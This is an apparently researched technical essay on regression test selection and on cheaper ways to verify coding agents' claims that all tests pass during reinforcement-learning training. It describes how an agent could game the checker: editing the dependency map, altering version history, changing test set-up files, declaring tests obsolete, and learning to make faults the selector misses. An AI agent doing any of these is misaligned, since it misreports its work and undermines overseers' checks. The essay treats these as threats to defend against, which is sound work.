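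Many real projects violate at least one of these conditions. Rothermel and Harrold conjecture that even then, tests of changed code are the better choice when there is time to run only some tests. That is plausible, but in such projects passing results support the claim about the whole suite without proving it.

### Coarser maps

Comparing individual statements can take more time than it saves. For one of the Java programs that Orso and colleagues studied, selecting tests with an earlier method took longer than running the whole suite. Object-oriented languages add to the work, because a change can alter what an unchanged statement does. Suppose a class inherits a method from its parent, and a programmer gives the class its own version. Existing calls elsewhere may now run the new version, even though nobody edited those calls.

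Their solution first uses a quick analysis to find the changed classes, the classes related to them by inheritance, and the classes that refer directly to any of these. It then compares statements only within that part of the program. On three Java programs of 70,000 to 532,000 lines, this saved 19, 36 and 63 percent of the testing time on average.

Later tools mostly dropped the statement-level comparison. Ekstazi, a selection tool for Java, records which files each test uses as it runs, and reruns the test if any of them has changed. A test that uses no changed file cannot execute a changed statement, so the basic safety argument still applies, under the same conditions. Selecting by file is less precise, because editing one function selects every test that uses its file, including tests that never call the function.

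Static selection avoids the recording run. It reads the code and builds a graph of which classes use or inherit from which others. If class A uses B and B uses C, it selects the tests of all three when C changes. It can select unnecessary tests, because A may use only a part of B that doesn't depend on C. It can also miss dependencies created through reflection, because the class name may appear only while the program runs.

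*An Extensive Study of Static Regression Test Selection in Modern Software Evolution* (Legunsen, Hariri and colleagues, 2016) compared these approaches on 985 revisions of 22 Java projects. It also tried a static technique that follows calls between individual methods (the functions inside a class). The times in the table include selecting the tests, running them and updating the dependency information.

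| Approach | Tests selected | Time relative to full suite | Revisions in which it missed a test that Ekstazi selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ekstazi | 20.6% | 68% | Not applicable |
| Static, by class | 29.4% | 65% | 0.2% |
| Static, by method | 43.8% | 695% | 10.6% |

The finer static analysis did worse in every respect. Two projects with very slow analyses inflate its average time, but it was slower than rerunning the full suite on 16 of the 22 projects. The last column uses Ekstazi as the reference, so it doesn't count tests that Ekstazi also missed.

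Ekstazi skipped about 80 percent of the tests but reduced testing time by only about a third, partly because some suites were short. In five projects whose full suites took less than five seconds, Ekstazi was slower on average than running every test. For the mathematics library Commons Math, whose full suite took 109 seconds, it needed 21 percent of that time. But longer suites did not always bring larger savings. For OpenTripPlanner, a route-planning program with a 278-second suite, Ekstazi still needed 71 percent of the full time.

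Companies often use the term "test impact analysis" for selecting tests from a map of tests and code, and they can build it into the system that compiles their software. *File-Level vs. Module-Level Regression Test Selection for .NET* (Vasic, Parvez and colleagues, 2017) describes a build system at Microsoft that tracks dependencies between modules, which are units of code larger than files. The system skips a task, such as running a module's tests, if nothing the task depends on has changed since the last successful build. Adding file-level selection cut testing time on one Microsoft project by a further 65 percent. On open-source projects, the file-level tool cut testing time by 44 percent.

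### Five tests, four files and a missing dependency

Suppose the shop's software has four source files and five tests, and a recording run on the old code produced this map:

| Test | Source files it used |
|---|---|
| test_tax | tax.py |
| test_cart | cart.py, tax.py |
| test_receipt | receipt.py, cart.py, tax.py |
| test_stock | stock.py |
| test_reorder | stock.py |

An agent changes the rounding in tax.py. The checker looks up the file and selects test_tax, test_cart and test_receipt. It skips the two stock tests because they never use tax.py. The full suite passes if all five tests passed before the change, the conditions hold, and the three selected tests pass after it.

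Suppose the agent also edits settings.json, a configuration file, and accidentally raises the stock level at which the shop orders new goods from 5 to 50. The code in stock.py reads this number, and test_reorder checks that the shop doesn't order more while 20 items remain, so the test would fail. But the recording tool tracked only source files, so the map has no entry for settings.json, and the checker selects the same three tests as before. They all pass, and the checker wrongly concludes that the whole suite passes.

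The simplest remedy is to run the full suite whenever a patch changes a file that the map does not cover. Skipping this rerun for documentation changes would save time, provided that no test reads the documentation. A better map reduces the number of full reruns. Celik, Vasic and colleagues (2017) built RTSLinux, which records file use through the kernel, the core of the operating system. It follows every process that a test starts, in any language. Such a recorder would link test_reorder to settings.json, so the checker would select that test when the file changes.

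### When an agent writes the change

An agent's patch can create dependencies that the map lacks. Suppose the agent edits stock.py so that it uses a rounding function from tax.py. The checker reruns both stock tests because stock.py has changed. The agent then edits the rounding function. If the checker compares the code only with the version before this second edit and uses the old map, it selects the three tests of tax.py and skips the stock tests, which now depend on the rounding function too. Comparing the final code with the original snapshot picks up both edits, so the checker also selects the stock tests.

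A new file can affect a test even if the patch changes none of the files that the test used. Some programs load every file in a plug-in folder, and a Python program may load a new file named json.py in place of the standard module of that name. The checker should run the full suite when a patch adds a file in a place where the program searches for code. Alternatively, the recorder can log folder listings and failed searches as well as the files that each test opens.

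A small edit to test set-up code can also affect many tests. Projects often have code that runs before whole groups of tests, for instance to create a database or set a fixed date. With pytest, a common tool for running Python tests, this code is usually in files named conftest.py. An agent that edits such a file can change or skip every test that relies on it, and a map that covers only product code would select none of those tests. The checker should restore the original tests and set-up files before the rerun. If the task requires changing the set-up, the checker should run every test that uses it.

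The skipped tests' old results apply only to the old environment, which is another reason to rerun tests in a fresh copy of that environment. If a patch legitimately requires a new version of a library, the argument that tests can be safely skipped no longer applies to those that use the library, and the checker should run the full suite with the new version.

An agent that can edit the dependency map can control which tests the checker runs. If it deleted the entry for test_reorder, the checker would skip that test and miss any failure. An honest agent can cause the same problem by running a selection tool that updates the map after each run, because the tool may then treat the agent's faulty version as the starting point. The checker should therefore use a map built before the rollout starts and kept, along with the selection program, outside the agent's environment. It should also identify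 changes by comparing the files themselves with the snapshot, since an agent may be able to alter the project's version history.

If an agent could declare tests obsolete, it could discard any test that its patch breaks, so the task's author should list the obsolete tests in advance. If there is no list and an agent disputes an old test, a person or a separate review has to decide whether the test still applies.

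These safeguards reduce the savings, because several end in a full rerun. If 15 percent of patches need a full rerun and the rest need a fifth of the suite's running time, the average check takes 32 percent of the full time instead of 20 percent. The published savings also come largely from changes by human programmers, and agents may edit more files per task.

The map takes less work to maintain in training than in ordinary development, where it must be updated as the code changes. All rollouts of a training task start from the same snapshot, so they can share one map. With eight rollouts and a 10-minute suite, full reruns take 80 minutes. One full run to record the map, followed by eight 2-minute selections, takes 26 minutes plus the overhead of recording. The map can be reused if the same task comes up again later in training.

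### Giving the map to the agent

An impact map can also help an agent avoid regressions before it submits its work. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) presents a tool for this purpose, called Test-Driven Agentic Development. The tool reads a Python project without running it and builds a graph of files, functions, classes and tests, with links for function calls, imports and inheritance. It connects tests to code mainly by name and location, for example by matching test_foo.py with foo.py.

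TDAD then scores how strongly each test relates to a changed file. A weight for the type of link makes up 70 percent of the score, and a measure of confidence in the link makes up the other 30 percent. A test that directly targets the changed code scores 0.965, one that depends on the file as a whole scores 0.71, one that reaches the code through a chain of calls scores about 0.66, and one that only imports the file scores 0.485. By default, the tool selects at most 50 tests. The agent receives the resulting map as a text file, with 20 lines of instructions to fix the bug, search the map for related tests, run them and repair any failures.

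This selection is not safe. If a change affects 200 tests, a limit of 50 leaves out at least 150. Alonso and colleagues also acknowledge that reading the code cannot reveal dependencies that arise only while the program runs. An incomplete map can still help an agent if it points to tests the agent would otherwise have ignored.

Alonso and colleagues tested the tool on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small model that they ran on consumer hardware. Without the map, the agent's patches broke 562 of 9,245 pass-to-pass tests, or 6.08 percent. With the map, they broke 155 of 8,536, or 1.82 percent. Telling the agent to write tests first, without giving it a map, raised the breakage to 799 of 8,040, or 9.94 percent.

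Almost all of the reduction, 390 of 407 failures, comes from two tasks in the astronomy library Astropy. In one, the agent broke all 322 tests without the map and 12 with it. In the other, it broke all 80 without the map and submitted no patch with it, so the task dropped out of the count. With both tasks excluded, the failure rate is 1.81 percent without the map and 1.74 percent with it.

The number of patches that broke at least one test barely changed either, from 26 of 86 without the map to 25 of 74 with it. With the map, the agent submitted no patch on 26 tasks, up from 14, and solved 29 tasks, down from 31. The map may help prevent an occasional severe regression, but this experiment gives little evidence that it makes regressions less common.

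A second trial used 25 tasks, a different small model and a different agent program. The agent solved eight tasks with the map and six without it, and broke no tests in either case. The difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance, and Alonso and colleagues did not test larger models.

If agents start using such maps, a checker should not rely on the same one. An agent that has run the mapped tests and fixed every failure leaves behind only the regressions that the map misses, and a checker with the same map would miss them too. The agent can use TDAD's map, while the checker selects tests from its own recording of what each test used.

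## Selecting tests by predicted failure

Safe selection mostly runs tests that pass. At Facebook, a typical change to the mobile apps could affect roughly ten thousand tests, and almost 99.9 percent of the tests selected this way passed. Predictive test selection instead chooses tests by how likely they are to fail. Programmers train a model on past changes and their test results, then run only the tests that the model rates most likely to fail. This can save more time than selecting tests with a dependency map, but unlike safe selection, it can skip a test that would have failed. The only evidence that this seldom happens is how well the model did on earlier changes.

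### Facebook's system

*Predictive Test Selection* (Machalica, Samylkin and colleagues, 2018) describes the system Facebook built. To collect training data, Facebook randomly sampled nearly a quarter of all submitted changes and ran every test that depended on the changed code, using spare machines in off-peak hours. Each training example pairs one change with one test and records whether the test failed. The researchers used about three months of data and held back the most recent week to measure the model's accuracy.

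The model gives every pair of change and test a score between 0 and 1, without using the code itself as input. For the change, it uses the types of the changed files and how often programmers had edited them in the past 3, 14 and 56 days. For the test, it uses its recent failure rates, its project and the number of test cases it contains. It also uses the distance between the changed files and the test in the dependency map. The model consists of gradient-boosted decision trees, which are small trees of yes-or-no questions built in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

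The system runs every test whose score reaches a threshold, plus a fixed number of the highest-scoring tests, however low their scores. Suppose a change to the shop's software gives test_tax a score of 0.40, test_cart 0.12 and test_receipt 0.03. A threshold of 0.10 selects test_tax and test_cart. If another change left all three below 0.10, the system would still run the fixed number of highest-scoring tests.

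Such a model can learn to predict random failures if its training data includes flaky tests. When collecting data, Facebook therefore ran each failing test up to ten times and counted a failure only if every run failed. Flaky failures were about four times as common as consistent ones. Facebook also trained a model without this filter and used it to select 15 percent of the dependent tests. That model appeared to catch 90 percent of failures, but it caught only about 70 percent of the consistent ones.

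### Failing tests and faulty changes

Machalica and colleagues use three measures:

- Selection rate is the number of selected tests divided by the number that depend on the changed code.
- Test recall is the share of failing tests that the system selects.
- Change recall is the share of faulty changes for which the system selects at least one failing test.

Suppose ten faulty changes each break five tests, and the system selects four of the five for each change. Test recall is 40 out of 50, or 80 percent, but change recall is 100 percent, because one failing test is enough to show that a change is faulty.

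Facebook's system selected less than a third of the dependent tests, yet it caught more than 95 percent of test failures and flagged more than 99.9 percent of faulty changes with at least one failing test. Compared with running all dependent tests, it needed a third as many test runs and half as many machines.

Change recall is the right measure for checking an agent's claim that all tests pass, since a single repeatable failure refutes the claim. But it depends on how many tests a bug breaks. If a selector caught each failing test independently with a probability of 95 percent, it would catch a change that breaks *k* tests with probability 1 − 0.05^*k*, which is 95 percent for one test, 99.75 percent for two and 99.99 percent for three. Real misses aren't independent, so these figures are only a guide. Still, the median artificial bug in the training projects of *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*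 broke a single test, and it would be unwise to expect Facebook's 99.9 percent for such bugs.

Facebook could also tolerate misses more easily than a training system can. It ran all tests on the main version of the code every few hours, so it usually found missed regressions before a release. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded when the tests miss a regression, and it may have learned from that reward before anyone runs the full suite.

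### Combining predictions with a dependency map

Few open-source projects have enough stored test results to train such a model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) worked around this in *Comparing and Combining Analysis-Based and Learning-Based Regression Test Selection* by using mutants, which are copies of a program containing a small artificial fault. They trained models on mutants of an early version of each of ten Java projects, then evaluated them on later versions, with mutants in the lines that programmers had changed.

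The models ranked only the tests that a dependency tool had already selected. Ekstazi, the file-based tool from the previous section, selected 54 percent of tests on average, and adding the best model cut this to 40 percent. Models trained to imitate Ekstazi did worse than those trained to predict failures, cutting the share only to 48 percent. With STARTS, a static tool that tracks dependencies between classes, the best model cut the share from 69 to 54 percent.

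These savings are best cases, because Zhang and colleagues set each threshold after seeing the results, at the level that included every failing test. A checker must choose the threshold beforehand. The time saved also varied. On one project, selecting and running the tests took 111 seconds instead of 157, while on another it took 6.7 seconds either way.

A checker can keep the guarantee of safe selection by using the scores only to order the tests. It runs the tests most likely to fail first and stops when it confirms a failure. If it confirms none, it runs the whole safe selection. This saves time only on faulty patches.

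### Later deployments

*Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (Plyusnin, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a production system at T-Technologies that selects tests of a mobile app's user interface. *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a production system that looks for new failures in code already submitted to Google's shared repository.

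| System | Tests run | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Under 33% of dependent tests | Over 95% of failing tests; over 99.9% of faulty changes |
| T-Technologies, larger selection | 15% of all tests | 95% of failing tests |
| T-Technologies, usual selection | 0.8% of all tests | 26% of failing tests |
| Google | 25% of affected tests | 85% of breaking changes |

T-Technologies' full suite took 202 minutes, the larger selection took 36, and the usual selection of at most 50 tests per change took 7. The company relies on nightly full runs to find the failures that the selected tests miss. Its older tool, based on a coverage map, ran 43 percent of the tests and caught 21 percent of the failures. A random 43 percent of the tests would be expected to catch more, so either the map was poor or many of the failures were unrelated to the change. The comparison is therefore weak evidence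 against coverage maps in general.

At Google, a random quarter of the affected tests would have caught 56 percent of the breaking changes, compared with 85 percent for the model. The system cut the median time to detect a breakage from 107 minutes to 37. Google also kept its slower comprehensive runs.

Google's catch rate is well below Facebook's, probably in part because these changes had already been tested before submission. Google also uses machine learning to choose those earlier tests, so many of the easily predicted failures were probably already gone. A checker has the same difficulty when an agent has already repaired the failures it found. The model also did better on changes that broke at least ten tests than on breaking changes overall. That fits the arithmetic above, but it may also be because Google excluded changes that broke few tests from the training data, since their labels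 were unreliable.

*Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on BMW's autonomous-driving software, the code-analysis product Teamscale and the development platform GitLab. One model was trained on past failures and the other on which tests programmers had edited together with which code. On a scale where 1 is nearly ideal and a random test order gets about 0.5, the failure-trained model scored 0.93 to 0.98 and the other 0.86 to 0.91. The second model could be useful for training projects that have a version history but no stored test results. It also has an advantage for tests with no record of earlier failures, which made up 39 percent of the failing tests in the study.

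### Changes written by agents

None of these studies reports separate results for agent-written changes, so it is unclear how well a learned selector works on such changes. The tool that Alonso and colleagues tested with agents does not learn from past failures.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes what may be the closest deployed system. It uses a learned risk score to help decide which changes can go in with less human review. The score predicts production incidents, not test failures. In the paper's example, flagging 10 percent of changes catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. By default, only the lowest-risk 5 percent of human-written changes qualify for less review. The limit is 20 percent for changes by AI and other automated tools, or 50 percent if they come from approved sources.

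A model trained on human changes may do worse on an agent's changes because the two differ, a problem known as distribution shift. *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026) distinguishes shifts between authors from shifts over time. Replacing human programmers with an agent that is still learning involves both. Shifts over time can make predictions worse on their own. Earlier research reviewed in *KG-Commit* (2026) found that models for predicting risky changes become less accurate as projects evolve.

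Some evidence suggests that agents' changes differ from human ones. In a small sample from *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), changes by the agent OpenHands added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for human changes in the same projects. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) discusses an earlier comparison, which found that agent-supported changes more often add tests, while human changes more often modify or delete existing tests. New tests have no failure history for a model to use.

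*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' contributions were slightly less likely than human ones to introduce bugs. A selector could still miss more of the agents' bugs if those bugs break tests that it ranks low.

### How a 99.9 percent catch rate can fall

Facebook's change recall is an average over past changes, mostly by people who had no reason to get around the selector. Two selectors with the same average can have very different weak spots. Suppose selector A catches 90 percent of the faulty changes in a low-risk group and all faulty changes outside it. If that group makes up 1 percent of past faulty changes, A catches 99.9 percent overall. Selector B catches only half of the faulty changes in its low-risk group and all the others, but the group makes up just 0.2 percent of past faulty changes, so B also catches 99.9 percent overall. The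 table shows what happens when the low-risk group grows and neither selector changes.

| Low-risk share of faulty changes | Selector A catches | Selector B catches |
|---|---|---|
| As in the past data | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 99% | 95% |
| 50% | 95% | 75% |
| 90% | 91% | 55% |

Reinforcement learning can cause this growth even if the agent has no information about the selector. A faulty patch gets no reward if the selected tests catch it and full reward if they miss it, so training reinforces the kinds of fault that they miss. With Facebook's inputs, this might be a fault in a rarely edited file, far from the test that it breaks. Always running a fixed number of top-scoring tests gives some protection, because some tests then run even when the whole change looks harmless, and a fault escapes only if every test it breaks ranks too low to be run. If tests are selected by a score threshold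 alone, training could lead the agent to make changes that score just below it, as can happen when policies are trained against an audit threshold.

The effect would be small at first. If half of the 512 rollouts in a training step produce faulty patches and the selector misses one in 1,000 of those, the agent is rewarded for a faulty patch about once every four steps. Correct patches earn the same reward far more often, so the agent may learn to do the task properly. It is most likely to learn to produce faulty patches when correct ones are rare and the faults the selector misses are easy to repeat.

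### Retraining on random full runs

One solution is to keep retraining the model, as Facebook did every week. Facebook's training data came from running all the dependent tests on randomly chosen changes, including changes for which the current model predicted no failures. The random choice is essential because a selector trained only on the tests it selected would have no data on the failures it missed. The same runs also show how well the selector works on the agent's current changes.

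Random full runs reduce the savings, however. If a developer runs the full suite on a random quarter of rollouts and a third of it on the others, testing takes half as long as full reruns, instead of a third. A quarter may also not be enough to catch a problem early. Of the 13 mistaken rewards in the example, it would expose about three over the whole training run, which gives the model little to learn from. If selector B's low-risk group grows to half of all faulty changes, the selector misses 64 faults per step, and the random runs expose about 16 of them. Retraining could probably correct this quickly, but by then the agent has already learned the behaviour.

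A weekly schedule would also be too slow. Fifty steps would take roughly two days at the rollout times Zeng and colleagues measured, if all the rollouts in a step ran at once. Google waits a week to label its data because its automatic search for the change that caused each failure can take that long or longer. A training system can label a rollout as soon as the full suite finishes, so it could retrain the selector every few steps, although the agent would then start adapting to the new version.

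More data won't help if the model's inputs cannot separate harmful changes from harmless ones. If both involve the same file and look alike in every other input, the model can only score all such changes higher, which means running more tests. Giving it the code might help, but the evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues got worse results from the changed lines than from class names alone. When Plyusnin and colleagues added information from the code to their model, its 50 highest-ranked tests included an average of 82 percent of each change's failing tests, up from 47 percent. But the time needed to make the predictions rose from 22 seconds to 420, which is longer than any full test suite in SWE-Duel takes to run.

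## Random sampling of tests and of agent attempts

A checker that picks tests at random needs no dependency map, failure history or trained model, and an agent cannot know in advance which tests will run. The chance of catching a fault depends only on how many tests the fault breaks and how many tests the checker runs. When a fault breaks only one or two tests, that chance is low. The checker can also pick agent attempts at random, running the full suite on a few and skipping the rest. This often finds fewer false claims but gives a better estimate of how common they are.

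### The chance of finding a failing test

Suppose a suite has N tests, a patch makes k of them fail, and the checker runs n tests, with every set of n equally likely. There are C(N, n) such sets, where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from N. The checker misses the regression only if all n tests come from the N − k that pass, and C(N − k, n) of the sets are like that. The detection probability, meaning the chance that the check exposes the false claim, is therefore

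1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n).

With one failing test, the chance that the sample includes it is n/N. With k failing tests, the chance of including at least one is close to 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the share of tests that the checker runs. The table gives results for a suite of 2,000 tests.

| Failing tests | Detection probability with 100 random tests | Random tests needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
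| 1 | 5% | 1,900 |
| 2 | 10% | 1,553 |
| 5 | 23% | 901 |
| 10 | 40% | 517 |
| 60 | 96% | 96 |

A sample of 100 tests usually catches a patch that breaks 60 tests, but 19 times out of 20 it misses a patch that breaks only one. If all 100 tests pass, the checker can rule out 58 or more failures with 95 percent confidence, but cannot rule out 57 or fewer at that level.

Election auditors do the same calculation when they recount a sample of precincts by hand. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, give a formula simple enough for a pocket calculator. To find at least one of k bad items among N with probability c, an auditor should check (N − (k − 1)/2) × (1 − (1 − c)^(1/k)) items, rounded up. They prove that this number is never too small, and in their trials it was never more than one too large.

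An election auditor has an advantage over a test checker, because a little fraud can't change who won, while a single failing test makes "all tests pass" false. In one example from Aslam and colleagues, a candidate wins by 1 percent in a county with 400 precincts. If a cheat would not dare to alter more than 20 percent of the votes in any precinct, reversing the result takes at least 10 precincts, and a sample of 103 has a 95 percent chance of including one of them. Aslam and colleagues note that detecting any fraud at all would require checking everything, and the same applies to detecting any failing test.

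Real regressions often break few tests. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Random Regression Test Prioritization*, Yi, Wang and colleagues used 2,980 test runs with failures from Java projects, counting each test class (a group of related tests) as one test. In 98 percent of the runs, ten or fewer test classes failed. One run had 2,118 test classes and a single failure. A random 5 percent sample would have had a 5 percent chance of catching that failure, and in most other runs it would have had at most about a 40 percent chance of catching any failure.

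### Random selection in experiments

Random selection has nevertheless done well in some comparisons. The best known is *An Empirical Study of Regression Test Selection Techniques* (Graves, Harrold and colleagues, 2001). It used nine C programs, including the seven small ones and the internet game from Rothermel and Harrold's experiments, with 200 test suites for each. For every changed version of a program, the study measured how often the selected tests exposed a fault that the full suite exposed.

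| Method | Tests selected | Detection relative to the full suite (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimization | Usually one | 16% |
| Random quarter | 25% | 88% |
| Safe selection | 60% (median) | 100% |

Minimization here means choosing the smallest set of tests that covers the changed code. On average, random selection matched it with fewer than five extra tests. Safe selection used Rothermel and Harrold's algorithm. In half of the program versions, a random selection of the same average size found at least 96.7 percent as many faults as safe selection when the suites had been built to cover every branch of the code, and at least 89 percent as many when the suites had been assembled randomly.

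These results overstate how well random selection works, because the faults broke many tests. By the formula, a random quarter of the tests has an 88 percent chance of catching a fault that breaks seven or eight tests. The seven small programs included only faults that at least three of their tests could find. They also had at least 30 tests for each branch, so a fault in one place tended to break several tests.

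The internet game, the largest of the programs, is more like the projects where partial reruns would save time. Safe selection needs few of its tests, and a random selection of the same size fell more than 3.3 percent short of safe selection's detection rate in all five modified versions. For one of the small programs, safe selection kept about 99 percent of the tests, so it saved little.

Newer comparisons are mixed, and mostly less favourable to random sampling. Kondareddy and colleagues reported that a random quarter of the affected tests at Google would have caught 56 percent of breaking changes, which is what the formula gives for a fault that breaks about three tests. Leong, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Transition-based Test Selection Algorithms at Google*, compared five simple selection rules with random choice. Rules based on recent changes to the code did best, and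 rules based on earlier test results also beat random choice. A rule based on how many folders a test shared with the changed files did no better than random choice. In *Continuous and Resource Managed Regression Testing* (2019), random picks of 5 to 25 tests from 1,254 were about as likely as an earlier published method to find nothing, but did worse on the other measures.

Some published figures for random selection are unreliable. Plyusnin and colleagues report that 50 random tests out of 6,580 included 0.08 percent of the failing tests, compared with 47 percent for their trained model. On average, 50 random tests should include 50/6,580, or 0.76 percent, of the failing tests, so their random baseline looks about ten times too low. The model would still be about 60 times better than chance. Yi and colleagues found a similar problem in research on test ordering, where at least five of the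 100 most cited papers report average or median scores for random ordering that are below the mathematical minimum. They attribute the errors to too few random trials and recommend calculating the exact value instead.

### Sampling tests or sampling rollouts

Ignoring set-up time, a checker with 5 percent of the full testing time can either run a random 5 percent of the tests on every rollout or run the full suite on a random 5 percent of the rollouts. If p is the fraction sampled and k is the number of tests that a rollout fails, sampling tests exposes a given false claim with probability of about 1 − (1 − p)^k, and sampling rollouts exposes it with probability p. These probabilities are equal when one test fails, but when ten fail, sampling tests catches about 40 percent of the false claims and sampling rollouts catches 5 percent.

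Running a random 5 percent of the tests on every rollout finds as many failing tests on average as rerunning the full suite on a random 5 percent of rollouts. If a patch breaks ten tests, either method finds an average of half a failing test per rollout. But a full rerun finds all ten at once, when one would be enough to refute the claim that the tests pass. Sampling tests spreads the same number of failures over more rollouts, so it can catch more false claims.

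Both methods will probably miss a single false claim that involves one failing test, but they can detect a fault that recurs. If 64 rollouts break the same single test and the checker makes a new random choice each time, it has a 96 percent chance of catching at least one of them.

Set-up time is a reason to sample rollouts rather than tests, because a rollout that the checker skips needs no test environment. *What helped, and what did not?* (2021), which compares ways of making continuous integration cheaper, recommends skipping whole test suites where possible, which also saves the time spent preparing the build. Let s be the set-up time and T the running time of the full suite. Running a share p of the tests takes s + pT per rollout. In the same total time, the checker could run the full suite on a share (s + pT)/(s + T) of the rollouts. The table uses p = 5 percent and the 90 seconds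 that Yuan and colleagues needed to prepare an ordinary container.

| Full suite | Time per rollout when sampling tests | Share of rollouts that could have a full rerun instead | Failing tests at which sampling tests detects more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 90.5 seconds | 90.5% | 46 or more |
| 10 minutes | 120 seconds | 17% | 4 or more |
| 1 hour | 270 seconds | 7% | 2 or more |

Sampling tests makes no sense for a 10-second suite, since almost all of the time goes into set-up. For an hour-long suite, sampling tests detects more than sampling attempts unless the patch breaks only one test. If the training system already prepares a fresh environment to score every rollout, neither method adds set-up time, and sampling tests detects more whenever at least two tests fail.

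A test run can also include set-up. In the mobile app that Plyusnin and colleagues studied, running a test requires compiling its module. Their selector at first took longer than the older tool, even though it ran fewer tests, partly because of this compilation and partly because the system reran every failing test several times. Randomly chosen tests come from all over a project, so they may require compiling most of it.

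Choosing whole files of tests reduces this overhead but can weaken detection. Suppose 2,000 tests are spread evenly over 100 files and the checker runs five random files, again 100 tests in total. The checker has a 42 percent chance of finding at least one of ten failing tests if they are in ten different files, but a 5 percent chance if they are all in the same file. Tests in one file often exercise the same code, so the second case is probably common. Yi and colleagues prove a related result for random test orders, which they score from 0 to 1 by how early the order exposes faults. Keeping each class's tests together can lower the average score by almost 0.5 and raise it by at most about 0.17.

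### Slow tests

Tests also differ in how long they take. Suppose 1,990 of the 2,000 tests take 0.1 seconds each and the other ten take 40 seconds each, for a total of about 10 minutes. A random sample of 100 tests takes 30 seconds on average, but 60% of samples contain no slow test and finish in 10 seconds, and the rest take 50 seconds or more.

The checker could instead spend its 30 seconds on 300 fast tests. If one test fails and it is equally likely to be any test in the suite, this raises the chance of catching the failure from 5 to 15 percent. But the slow tests would never run, and they may be the only tests that exercise the whole program at once. As a compromise, the checker could run 200 fast tests on every rollout and one random slow test on every fourth rollout. This still averages 30 seconds per rollout, and gives each fast test a 10 percent chance of running and each slow test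 a 2.5 percent chance. Sampling rollouts avoids this tradeoff, because every full rerun of correct code takes about the same 10 minutes.

### Counting failures and confirming that all tests pass

Running a random sample of tests gives an estimate of how many tests in the whole suite would fail. If x of n sampled tests fail in a suite of N tests, the estimate is x × N/n. For example, one failure in a sample of 100 tests from a suite of 2,000 gives an estimate of 20 failures. This estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over all possible samples equals the true number of failures.

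Training systems usually give an all-or-nothing reward instead, which *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) describes as standard for generated code. The obvious way to estimate this reward from a sample is to give 1 if every sampled test passes and 0 otherwise. A patch that breaks any test should receive 0, but with a 5 percent sample, the estimate averages 0.95 for a patch that breaks one test and 0.60 for a patch that breaks ten.

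No other formula can remove this bias. Suppose a checker runs one test, chosen at random, from a suite of two, and gives a score of a if it passes and b if it fails. For the score to be unbiased, its average must be 1 when both tests pass, so a = 1, and 0 when both fail, so b = 0. But then the average is 1/2 when exactly one test fails, and it should be 0.

The general proof works the same way. Let g(x) be the score that the checker awards when x sampled tests fail. The average score is the sum, over all x, of

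g(x) × C(k, x) × C(N − k, n − x) / C(N, n).

Here C(k, x) and C(N − k, n − x) are polynomials in k of degree x and n − x. Their product has degree n, so the average score is a polynomial in k of degree at most n, whatever g is. The correct reward is 1 when k = 0 and 0 for every k from 1 to N. A nonzero polynomial with N distinct zeros must have degree at least N, so an unbiased score requires n = N, which is the full suite. Using which tests failed, as well as how many, doesn't help, because averaging over all the ways to place k failures again gives a polynomial in k of degree at most n.

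The same limit holds if test results are independent random events. Lengyel's *Note on the Unbiased Estimation of a Function of the Parameter* cites a theorem Kolmogorov proved in 1950. Given n independent trials that each succeed with probability q, a function of q can be estimated without bias if and only if it is a polynomial of degree at most n. The chance that all N tests pass is q^N, which has degree N, so an unbiased estimate of it needs at least N trials.

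Extra knowledge can make an unbiased estimate possible without making it useful. If the checker knew that no patch breaks more than two tests, a sample of 100 from 2,000 would be enough for an unbiased score. That score would be 1 for no failures in the sample, −19 for one failure and about 365 for two. These values average out correctly but would be absurd as rewards. Goodman (1949), in *On the Estimation of the Number of Classes in a Population*, met the same difficulty in estimating how many different kinds of thing a population contains. He proved that only one unbiased estimate exists when the sample is large enough, and warned that it "can be very unreasonable".

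One way to avoid this problem is to reward the share of tests passed, which a random sample of tests can estimate without bias. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) describes a version that gives harder tests more weight. But under an unweighted pass rate, a patch that breaks one test in 2,000 earns a reward of 0.9995, so the agent has almost no reason to avoid small regressions.

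Full reruns of randomly chosen rollouts avoid the problem, because each rerun shows whether every test passes. The average over those rollouts is an unbiased estimate for all rollouts, and dividing by the probability of a rerun can correct the rewards in a similar way. Suppose all 512 rollouts in a training step claim that the tests pass, but 51 of them have each broken one test. Running a random 5 percent of the tests on every rollout would expose two or three false claims on average. It would expose about as many if only six rollouts had made false claims and each had broken ten tests. Full reruns of 26 rollouts would find two or three false claims on average in the first case and usually none in the second. The estimate for a single step is rough because the counts are so small, but it becomes more accurate as reruns accumulate over many steps.

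### Always running the affected tests

A checker with a dependency map can do much better than choosing tests purely at random. It can use stratified sampling, which divides the tests into groups and samples each group at a different rate. It would run all the tests that the change can affect, according to the map, and a random sample of the others.

Suppose a change affects 60 of the 2,000 tests and the checker can run 100. It runs all 60 affected tests and 40 of the remaining 1,940.

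| Failing tests | 100 random tests | 60 affected tests and 40 others |
|---|---|---|
| One, among the affected tests | 5% | 100% |
| One, among the others | 5% | 2% |
| Ten, all among the others | 40% | 19% |

The affected tests make up 3 percent of the suite, so for a patch that breaks one test, stratified sampling is better if that test is among the affected ones more than 3 percent of the time. Any map that is better than guessing should meet that standard.

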